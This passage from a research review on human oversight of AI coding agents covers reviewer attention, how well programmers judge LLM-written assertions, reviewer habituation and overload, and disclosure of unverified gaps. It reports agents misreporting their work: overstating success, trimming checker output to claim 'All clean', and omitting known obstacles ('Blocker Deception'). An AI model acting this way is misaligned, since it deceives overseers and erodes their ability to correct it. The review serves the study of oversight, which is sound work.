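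Recent research on human reviewers has mostly not measured whether AI comments redirect their attention. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cited the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as its controlled evidence that AI reviews do this. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 people as they reviewed code, a method that can show what reviewers read as well as what they comment on. However, the study varied whether a label attributed the code to a language model, not whether an AI reviewer had commented on it. The same method could test for displaced search if researchers also counted the faults that the AI comments left out.

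Some designers already try to keep AI comments from changing where reviewers look for problems. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has finished their own. For *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) built an assistant with two modes for the Swedish company WirelessCar. In one, it summarised the change and pointed out possible problems before the developer started reading. In the other, it responded only when the developer asked a question, partly so that highlighted lines would not distract people from the rest of the code.

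Ten developers tried both modes on real pull requests and generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study did not count the faults they found, so it doesn't show whether the quieter mode kept the AI's comments from redirecting their search. The preference is a problem for any quieter design, because developers who don't know the code have the most use for a list of places to look and are probably the least able to tell what it leaves out.

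## Whether reviewers can judge the evidence an agent supplies

People who can't read everything a coding agent writes could instead check something shorter that the agent supplies, such as a set of tests, a few lines of code stating what the program must do, or a summary in plain English. Researchers have proposed several versions of this idea. Some developers already work this way, including one who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that test results were easier to review than code.

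Reviewing the evidence an agent supplies works only if people can tell a good test or summary from a bad one. If a reviewer approves a test that expects the wrong answer, incorrect code can pass it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) note that researchers had barely examined whether people can make this judgment, and they tested it on one kind of artifact, the assertion.

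### A check that is itself wrong

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. A postcondition is a condition that must hold whenever a function finishes. For the billing function, a postcondition could require the balance to equal the approved charges minus the refunds. A postcondition applies to every input the function receives, so one correct line can check what would otherwise take many ordinary tests, which each cover one input.

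Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a function that should check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. A language model wrote a postcondition for it. If the function answers yes, the postcondition searches the list for two numbers, i and j, that are closer than the threshold, and raises an error if it finds none. The search must not compare an entry with itself, because that distance is always zero. The condition `i != j`, which requires i and j to differ, was meant to prevent this.

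But i and j are the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list. The condition therefore also rules out two separate entries that have the same value, although no two numbers could be closer. The postcondition has a second fault, which is that it checks nothing when the function answers no. With a threshold of 0.5, it behaves like this:

| List | Function's answer | Is the answer right? | Postcondition |
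|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| 1, 3 | Yes | No | Raises an error |
| 1, 1.2, 3 | No | No | Passes |
| 1, 2, 2 | Yes | Yes | Raises an error |

A reviewer who tried only the first two cases would see the postcondition give the right result both times. But the postcondition would never reject a function that always answered no, and it rejects a correct function whenever a list contains a repeated number and no other close pair. An agent told to make the assertion pass could then break correct code by making it ignore repeated numbers.

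### Judging assertions by reading them

In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten postconditions that OpenAI models had written for short functions. About half of the postconditions were wrong. Participants saw each function and a description of its purpose, and the researchers told them to assume the code was correct.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the postcondition was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. Those who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted one. As in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the extra time may have been a cause or a result of finding the error.

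If a rejection counts as a flag, these figures give a sensitivity d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion c of about 0.3. Participants could barely tell right postconditions from wrong ones, and this was a larger problem than their tendency to accept. Removing that tendency would not have helped much, because someone with the same sensitivity and no leaning would judge only about 62% of each kind correctly.

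If one in five of an agent's postconditions were wrong, then at these rates about 15% of the ones a programmer approved would still be wrong. A programmer's approval would therefore be only somewhat stronger evidence than a pass on the agent's own tests in the earlier invented example.

Accuracy varied greatly between functions. Kaufman and colleagues looked more closely at three functions where people did much better on one of the two postconditions than on the other, and two where they did about equally well on both. About 14 people had judged each postcondition.

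| What the function does | Accepted the correct postcondition | Accepted the wrong postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the numbers that two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| Checks whether any two numbers are close | 77% | 82% |
| Checks whether two strings of brackets can balance | 18% | 18% |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 61% | 40% |
| Checks whether one of three integers is the sum of the others | 82% | 25% |

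For the first three functions, people accepted the wrong postcondition about as often as the correct one. These extreme cases overstate the general problem, but they suggest that a verdict can depend almost entirely on how an assertion looks.

People did best on the sum of three integers, where the wrong postcondition left out a requirement stated in the function's description, that all three numbers be integers. Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging postconditions for these five functions. They often compared the postcondition with the description piece by piece, which quickly reveals a missing requirement. This method is much less useful for `i != j`, because the description mentions two numbers and the postcondition seems to require two different numbers, so the pieces appear to match.

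Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. Reviewers at work might do better, since they can run an assertion, while these participants were answering an online survey. But the participants also had an advantage, because they could rely on the code being correct. A reviewer who reads an assertion to avoid reading the code can compare it only with the intended behaviour. The postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models surely write fewer bad ones, but that doesn't make people better at spotting those that remain.

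### Explanations that added confidence

Language models usually explain what they write, so the experiment also tested explanations. Some postconditions had no comment, and others had a comment that described them exactly, added a condition, left one out, or did both. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help, but they found no overall benefit. Even the exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy, although people spent about 20 seconds longer on a postcondition that had one.

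Comments that left out a condition did some harm. One described a result as sorted and drawn from both lists, but omitted the requirement that it contain no duplicates. People judged 54% of postconditions correctly with such comments and 63% with no comment, but they were more confident with the comments (4.25 compared with 3.99).

The evidence for higher confidence is fairly good (p = 0.005), though the increase is small. The evidence for lower accuracy is weaker, because the significant comparison was with exact comments rather than with the absence of comments, and a p-value of 0.037 could easily arise by chance in a study that made several comparisons. Kaufman and colleagues report no similar harm from comments that both added and omitted conditions. Perhaps an added condition gives the reader something to disagree with that an omission alone doesn't.

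### How work reports go wrong

A work report summarises far more than one function, and a reviewer can't run it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents working in public repositories. They call a claim unfaithful if the evidence contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the agent's records establish, so an unfaithful claim can still be true.

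To measure how common such claims are, the researchers took one report from each of a random sample of sessions and compared it with the record of what the agent had done up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers also tested automatic detectors on 2,356 claims. The detectors' published error rates imply that about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful.

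Yang and colleagues studied the types of claim in a different sample, made up of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "All changes are in place," but some controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent cut a code checker's output down to one harmless line and reported "All clean" |
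| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without having isolated it |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy," but the health result was for an older version |

(A claim can have more than one problem, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Agents seem to have rarely invented work. False statements about whether or when the agent did something, which would include a test it never ran, made up 3.8% of the claims, and wrong accounts of what a check had found made up another 6.2%. The true share of invented or misreported checks could well be higher, because this sample contains only problems that users noticed, and users can notice a broken feature much more easily than a test that never ran.

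More often, the agent had done real work and run real checks, then drew too strong a conclusion. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested whether it started, using a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally." The user tried it immediately and it hung. Another agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done," but it had pushed them to the wrong repository. The changes reached the pull request only after the user questioned the report.

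A reviewer who confirmed that those 225 tests had passed would still have been wrong about the work. Comparing the report with the user's request wouldn't have helped either, because the agent has the request and can easily describe its work in the same terms. A reviewer can find the mismatch only by comparing the report with the code, the logs or the running program.

### How accurate the individual claims are

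A report full of true statements can make its few false ones more convincing. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) checked what Claude told its user while writing a 21,000-line program for recovering data formats from Apple software. No person wrote any of the code or tests. Two language models from different companies scored about 3,900 statements from the conclusions, highlighted passages and summary tables of Claude's replies, the parts a person would be most likely to read.

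| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| A single fact, such as the number of tests that passed | 94.3% |
| An explanation of how existing code works | 91.1% |
| A diagnosis of what caused a problem | 89.3% |
| A proposed fix | 79.4% |

The figure for proposed fixes is misleadingly low, because every proposal the user turned down counts as inaccurate. Without those proposals, the figure is 93.4%. A researcher rechecked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the kind of statement.

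Even a low rate of errors adds up over a long reply. Between a fifth and a quarter of Claude's replies contained at least one inaccurate statement, even without counting the proposed fixes. In one reply, Claude wrote that the program called certain functions "millions of times," half a minute after counting fewer than 300,000 calls to any one of them.

These error rates are lower than the one-fifth implied by Yang and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Leith studied a single project and left out statements that nobody could reproduce, while Yang and colleagues sampled many projects and included claims that only went beyond their evidence. Neither rate will hold for every agent and team.

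Even so, a reviewer can't learn much from a few spot checks. If 94% of factual statements are accurate and errors are independent, someone who checks five at random will find no mistake about 73% of the time. Factual statements are also the easiest to check and, in Leith's data, the most reliable. A reviewer who confirms a test count and then trusts the diagnosis below it is trusting a kind of statement that was wrong nearly twice as often.

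### Obstacles that an agent leaves out

An agent can also mislead a reviewer by leaving out information. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

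Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the GPT-6.2 safety report's finding that the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles." The word "known" excludes problems an agent never met, which it can't be expected to report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception."

Suppose the agent working on the billing program can't find the file of past refunds that its tests need. It makes up a few charges, tests the function on those and reports that all tests pass. The report is true, and a reviewer who checks the logs will confirm it. The reviewer would find the problem only if they asked what data the tests used, and the report gives them no reason to ask.

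OpenAI found that instructions it had added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This is encouraging because a team can easily add instructions without retraining a model. But a team that runs the same models in another tool would have to write its own instructions. Some omissions also presumably remain, so when a report mentions no obstacles, the reviewer still can't tell whether there were any.

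### Confident summaries and unread code

Some developers say they didn't read the code because the summary was well written. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding tools, most of them software engineers. One respondent wrote that "the confident tone did the reviewing for me," describing a change they had merged after only skimming it because the model had explained its approach confidently and listed the edge cases it claimed to handle.

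That is one person's account, but the other answers fit it. A quarter of respondents said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it, and 30% said they skim it or run it straight away. The rest read it but expect to miss subtle errors. People who reported reading more carefully were less likely to say they check an answer less when it is presented confidently (a correlation of −0.62), and they reported accepting faulty code less often (−0.53).

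All of this is self-reported, and each correlation compares two answers from the same people. Careful reading may prevent bugs, but people who think of themselves as conscientious may also give the more flattering answer to every question. Latif and colleagues acknowledge this and draw no causal conclusions. People also accept unchecked code for reasons other than confidence. One developer Latif and colleagues interviewed accepted output he doubted because he had already paid for the tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for).

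The researchers also watched 14 developers build a small application with their usual AI tools, which gives some evidence beyond self-report. Partway through, they asked each developer to explain, repair or change part of the application. Those who had written or deliberately read the relevant code went straight to the right file. Three others couldn't find it, and two of those three had judged the work almost entirely by how the application looked on screen. This shows that people who don't read the code can have trouble finding their way around it, but it doesn't show that a summary caused them to skip the reading.

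The assertion experiment gives some evidence that explanations do not replace reading, at least when the whole task fits on a screen. People spent longer on a postcondition when it had a comment. A summary of a large pull request saves far more work, so reviewers are presumably more tempted to read only the summary.

### What running an artifact adds

These results are mostly about people reading artifacts, but reviewers can also run tests and assertions. A reviewer who runs the faulty postcondition on the list 1, 2, 2 will see it reject the correct answer. They then have to decide whether two equal numbers count as close, which is much easier than noticing what `i != j` compares.

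In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers who thought aloud judged a postcondition wrong, they worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. Across all 50 judgements, 7 of the 12 that involved intuition were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. People may fall back on intuition when an assertion is hard, so the difference doesn't prove that working through examples made them more accurate.

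Leith recorded 105 occasions when Claude wrote code, and running Claude's own tests exposed a genuine error in 15 of them. In eight the test was wrong, in four the program was wrong, and in three Claude had not updated older tests after a correct change. A person who only read the eight faulty tests might easily have missed the mistakes. But running tests won't expose a misunderstanding that the agent has built into both the code and the tests, because the two will agree.

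In the conversations Yang and colleagues studied, users often exposed a false claim by trying the program themselves. One rebuilt the software, tested it on new data and reported that it was still broken. Because the sample contains only claims that someone successfully challenged, it can't show how often a user tried the program, saw nothing wrong and accepted a false report.

When a reviewer can't easily test a claim, a second program can check it against the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log of the agent's work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they asked the same model whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, the model found 60% of them. About 3% of the claims that the detector passed were unfaithful, which is far better than the programmers did on assertions. But the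 detector checks only what the agent claimed, so it could pass every sentence of a report that doesn't mention that a file is missing.

None of these studies compared reviewers who could run an artifact with reviewers who could only read the same artifact, so the support for running artifacts is indirect. The best evidence that it helps people is still the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where participants fixed most of the silent defects that their own checks exposed and almost none of the others. But many participants who failed to fix defects had also run the code, on inputs where it worked. A reviewer of the postcondition would do the same by trying only lists without repeated numbers.

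## Whether scrutiny declines with repeated approvals and heavier workloads

Most of the experiments so far lasted no more than a few hours, but a maintainer may review agents' work every day for months. If that person approves more and more of it, the agents may have improved, or the person may have stopped looking closely.

### Three reasons for approvals to rise

One explanation for a decline in scrutiny is justified trust, where the code gets better and reviewers find less to object to. Another is habituation, which means responding less to a repeated stimulus, as when people stop hearing a clock tick. A reviewer who has reviewed two hundred sound pull requests may approve the next one by reflex. A third is overload, where reviewers would still read carefully if they had the time.

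| | Justified trust | Habituation | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Rise for the code that improved | Rise for the familiar kind of code | Rise for all code, or more code merges with no review |
| Comments per change | Fall, because there are fewer problems | Fall, because reviewers look less closely | Fall, because reviewers have less time |
| Delay before a review | The same or shorter | The same or shorter | Longer |
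| Faults found later | Fewer, or no more than before | More, unless the code also improves | More, unless the code also improves |

Approvals and comments would change in the same way under all three explanations, so they can't show which is right. Delay and later faults are more informative, and it also helps to know whether reviewers treat human-written code differently. The explanations can all be true at once. Habituation should weaken after a surprise, which would fit the weak evidence from the coding experiment that a visible failure makes people briefly more careful.

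### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Reviewers in public projects approved agents' work more often as they gained experience with it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub at least ten times. They compared the early and late halves of each person's record, and also sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

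| Measure | Earlier | Later | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | Early and late halves |
| Reviews that approve the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Median delay before a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Early and late halves |

Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% less. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the pattern. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before, whereas these reviewers commented 22% less.

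The argument relies on comments as a measure of inspection, but a comment usually reports a problem, so better code would get fewer comments even from someone who read every line. Some of the drop may also come from the rise in approvals, which probably have fewer comments than other reviews. In the extreme case, where approvals had no comments and all other reviews had as many as before, that rise alone would cut the average from 1.01 to 0.81, which is nearly the whole drop.

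The approval rate is ambiguous too, because it is calculated per review rather than per pull request. A pull request that gets two rounds of comments and then an approval counts as one approval in three reviews. There were about 3.3 reviews per approval in the early period and about 2.7 in the late period. If agents needed slightly fewer rounds of correction, the approval rate would rise by this much even if reviewers' standards stayed the same.

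The longer delay is the best sign of overload, but it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. It runs from when a pull request is opened to when the review is submitted, so it includes time in the queue. Reviewers may have had a backlog, or they may have left agents' work until last because no colleague was waiting for it.

### The comparison with human-written pull requests

Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories to check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient about everything. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% compared with 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for human-written work had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. The gap was wider in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human-written work.

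This makes general leniency an unlikely explanation and counts against the simplest kind of overload, in which reviewers hurry through everything. But it doesn't distinguish habituation from justified trust, because both predict a change only for agents' code, and the main agents all received updates during 2025.

Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. If approvals rose because the agents improved, they should rise with the date. In models fitted separately to each reviewer, approvals rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. This is weak evidence, because each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.

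Experience might also improve the code itself. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), analyzes GitHub records in which 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. Someone who both assigns tasks and reviews the results can learn to write better instructions. They would then approve more of the code as they gained experience, even if the agent and their own standards stayed the same.

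Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. They found that the size of pull requests barely changed, but later ones could still have contained fewer faults. Researchers could test this by giving fresh reviewers a shuffled mix of early and late approved changes, without dates, and counting the faults in each group.

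Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend. The share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. The two results can both be true, since more pull requests could get a review while each review became shallower. The results also cover mostly different months. Some of the trends in Agarwal and colleagues' data reversed depending on whether they counted the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer.

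### When the queue doubles

Review work has grown so much at some companies that overload is plausible. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of lines in a typical human-submitted change rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these figures imply about three times as many lines per developer.

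*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

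| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests with a written human comment nearly halved, to 21%. But there were 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so this works out at slightly more commented reviews per person than before. He and colleagues similarly found that the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

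This pattern fits overload well. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of detailed reviewing they could do, and they approved the extra work without comment. Habituation could produce the same numbers only if it happened to halve the rate of commenting just as the workload doubled.

Reviewers at this company did not review AI-written code less closely than other code either. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written changes got about 9% more human comments than others and were about as likely to get a human review. Some of the fall in human review was deliberate, since the company had begun to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

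Faults that appear after merging would be the best evidence of harm, but the available measures of them did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

This is some evidence that the thinner reviews did not let through many obvious faults. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, the code may have improved, or the lost comments may have been mostly about style. But a two-week count misses any fault that takes longer to appear. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, because their measures miss some defects and maintenance problems.

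### Tired reviewers who know they are falling short

Newman and colleagues, a group that includes three Microsoft researchers, surveyed developers at a large software company. Many developers said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Newman and colleagues asked how often each problem occurred and, separately, whether it had become more or less common since people began writing code with AI.

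| Problem | Occurs at least half the time | More common than before | Less common than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |

The 35% is a share of developers, not of reviews, and it measures whether they met their own standard. The 46% who often worried about having relied on AI came from a different group of respondents.

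If a reviewer wanted to read more thoroughly but didn't manage it, that sounds like overload rather than habituation. This survey could easily miss habituation, because someone who approves by reflex may feel that the review was adequate. Reviewers also reported fatigue. Of those who could compare, 56% agreed that code review drained them more than it used to (24% disagreed), and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it (19% disagreed). One interviewee, asked to stay in full control of the code, said that at some point "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line."

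AI reviewers did not seem to help developers keep up with reviews. Developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, probably because people with long queues are more likely to turn to AI.

Other developers say they have become more careful. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) draws on the survey of 239 practitioners that also asked about trust in tests. In it, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Yet of the 200 who gave a substantive answer about how their habits had changed, 62.5% described checking more actively, for example by running the code locally. One had "stopped glancing over boilerplate and test additions" and now examined them closely. These are self-reports, but they are hard to reconcile with a general shift toward automatic approval.

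Agarwal and colleagues offer a theory of two ways that heavier workloads make reviews shallower. In the theory, reviewers with more changes to read spend less time on each, and the load also reduces their motivation, so they read less carefully even when they have time. To develop it, the researchers used language models to analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then worked out by hand which causes and effects the writers described.

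Giving people more hours to work through a long review queue helps with the lack of time, but it could make the loss of motivation worse. One developer in the sample felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-written code than after twice as long writing code. The theory describes what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as claims for others to test. Some of the posts come from companies that sell review tools, and some may be AI-written.

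An experiment by Fan, Liu and colleagues gives some evidence that checking an AI's work is tiring. Sixty participants worked on three Python tasks with and without an AI assistant, according to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of the paper. The researchers kept the model the same but varied whether it offered suggestions in the code, answered in a chat or worked from a structured prompt. They used failures, pauses, rewritten code, switches between activities and the time before the code first compiled to estimate how much checking people had to do.

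The assistant made participants faster and more accurate and lowered their reported workload, but their stress and fatigue rose over the session. The measure of checking statistically accounted for part of that rise. This doesn't prove that checking caused the fatigue, because tired people also pause more and make more mistakes. The participants were also writing code, mostly in a single session, while reviewers read other people's code for months.

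*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes an experiment closer to reviewing, in which people had to understand existing code. AI assistance increased their workload for both short and long pieces of code. The researchers attribute this to people having to compare the code with the AI's output as well as understand it. Participants who knew the programming language well read more efficiently without AI, but using the assistant took about as much extra attention for them as for everyone else. Even good help with a review may therefore add to the reviewer's fatigue.

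### Whether overseeing agents wears down the ability to oversee them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent that usually works leaves its overseer little to do. The overseer gets less practice at the task and knows less about the state of the work, so is badly prepared when the agent fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

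Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, and tired overseers tend to approve whatever reads smoothly. Training on those approvals could lead the systems to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further even if nobody intended it. The argument is based on related findings, such as people's preference for AI systems that flatter them, rather than on a case where approvals in code review had this effect.

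Reviewers can make less effort without losing the ability to review. An overloaded reviewer, for example, can still read a change properly when given a free afternoon. The GitHub records and the company study measured what reviewers did, so they can provide evidence of a decline in effort but not in ability.

The evidence on whether people lose the ability to review comes mostly from other situations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. This suggests beginners may never acquire some of the skills needed for review, but it doesn't show that experienced reviewers lose them. In the flight-simulator experiment, people who had relied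 on a steady program still lagged behind after the researchers switched it off, but a single session is too short to show that a skill has faded.

Careful reviewing may build skill. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample say that reading AI-written changes closely teaches people to spot subtle bugs, while skimming leaves them with a poor understanding of the program and makes the next review harder. If they are right, overload could erode reviewers' skill by forcing them to skim. Newman and colleagues' respondents were divided on whether this has begun, with 43% saying that review had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the code and 38% disagreeing.

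Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and asks the person to authorise a long chain of steps. They also think that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The fall in unreviewed pull requests on GitHub suggests that people can adapt somewhat, at least in whether they review the work at all, but it doesn't measure how carefully they review it.

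Bodkin and colleagues expect the amount of AI-written work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The evidence for such overload is currently much stronger than the evidence that reviewers have lost their skills.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a decline in how often an overseer disagrees with the agent. But disagreement should also fall as the agent improves, so this measure has the same weakness as a rising approval rate. A direct test of ability would be to give experienced reviewers comparable code with known faults each year, with enough time to read it and no AI help.

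## What stating the unverified gaps does to scrutiny

People who miss a silent defect have often not thought about the part of the task that contains it, so an obvious remedy is to tell them which parts nobody checked. It is unknown whether this helps people who review AI-written code. No published experiment appears to have compared the number of faults found by reviewers given a clean report with the number found by reviewers given the same report and a list of unverified gaps.

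All the evidence is indirect and comes from related cases, such as shading on doubtful code, chatbot answers that express uncertainty, warning labels on news stories and special paragraphs in audit reports.

### Five notices for one function

Suppose the tests for the billing function never include a refund. A tool could attach any of five notices to the change:

| Kind of notice | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can do with it |
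|---|---|---|
| General caveat | "Automated checks cover basic functionality only. Please review carefully." | Read everything more carefully, with no hint of where to start |
| Label of AI authorship | "AI helped write this change." | Apply whatever they already believe about AI-written code |
| Confidence score | "Confidence that this change is correct: 82%" | Decide whether to read this change before others in the queue |
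| Highlighted passages | Shading on the line that adds approved charges | Start at that line |
| Gap disclosure | "No test includes a refund." | Enter a charge of 20 and a refund of 20, and see whether the balance is 0 |

All five notices could be accurate, but only the gap disclosure mentions refunds. With the other four, reviewers have to think of refunds themselves. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants missed the silent defects despite a general caveat.

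An agent that can describe a gap this precisely can often write the missing test instead, and it should. A notice is most useful for gaps the agent can't close, such as when it has no working database or the ticket doesn't say what should happen when someone refunds a cancelled charge. A person may be able to resolve either in a few minutes.

The case for disclosing gaps rests on three claims: disclosure shows reviewers where to look, keeps them from reading the lack of a warning as a sign that everything works, and means that checking takes less effort. Some evidence supports each claim, but each has a complication.

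### Shading the doubtful code

The closest evidence from programming comes from a study of highlighted passages, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023). Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues asked 30 employees of a large American technology company to repair three short Python programs each. OpenAI's Codex model had written the programs and made mistakes in all of them. Participants had ten minutes per program and could run a set of tests at any time.

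Each person saw three programs, one of them without highlights. In another, the highlights marked the tokens (words or symbols) to which Codex had assigned the lowest probability as it generated them. In the remaining one, they marked tokens that other programmers had tended to change. To identify those tokens, the researchers had nine people correct the programs beforehand, six per program, and selected every token that at least four of the six had edited.

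| | No highlights | Codex's own uncertainty | Other programmers' edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per program | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed at the end | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | None highlighted | 26% | 65% |
| The same tokens, changed by people who saw no highlights | Not applicable | 23% | 47% |

Highlights based on other programmers' edits made people more likely to change the marked code. Highlights based on Codex's uncertainty had little effect, because they often fell on correct code, such as the word that begins a function. So marking a possible problem can direct a programmer's work, but only if the marked code looks wrong on inspection.

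The benefit for the finished programs is less certain. The difference in tests passed could be due to chance, and the time saved compared with no highlights was only borderline significant. The conditions were also close to the best case, since the highlights came from people's earlier repairs of the same programs. The method would miss many silent defects because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, it would never highlight a mistake that programmers tend to overlook.

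The highlights didn't measurably reduce editing in the rest of the code. People left 87% of unhighlighted tokens alone, compared with 79% of all tokens when there were no highlights, but the 79% includes the error-prone tokens that people would have changed anyway. Without those tokens, the figure is also about 87%, by a rough calculation from the published averages. Most of the remaining code needed no edits, though, so people might have paid less attention to it without editing it less.

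Highlighting can't mark code that is missing. One of the programs, which converted numbers to base 7, passed all the supplied tests after a single highlighted zero was deleted, but it still failed on an edge case because it had no code to handle it. Three of the nine people with the edit-based highlights submitted the program with this fault, as did three of ten with the other highlights and two of eleven with none. These numbers are too small to show whether highlights made the fault easier to miss, but several participants said they took a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was correct.

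The billing function has the same kind of fault, because no line subtracts the refund and a tool can't highlight a line that doesn't exist. The best reason to expect more from a gap disclosure than from highlights is that a sentence can describe something missing. A sentence can also suggest what to do, whereas one participant complained that a highlight didn't show whether to delete something or add to it.

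Participants also saw a mock-up that gave the whole program one confidence score, and they generally disliked it. One pointed out that anything below 100% would still need debugging. Another would probably have thrown away code with a low score and started again.

### Answers that admit doubt

Research on chatbots gives better evidence about whether admitting doubt stops people from accepting wrong answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that are hard to look up. Some had no AI help, while the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four of the questions.

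One group saw the AI's answers without any hedging. For two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems").

This study has a counterpart to each condition needed to test the effect of disclosing gaps. People answered 74.2% of the questions correctly with no AI output, 63.9% with unhedged AI answers, and 72.8% with some first-person hedges. The first-person hedges therefore recovered most of the accuracy people had lost by seeing the AI's answers. With impersonal hedges, people answered 67.9% correctly, which was not significantly better than with no hedges.

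An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong:

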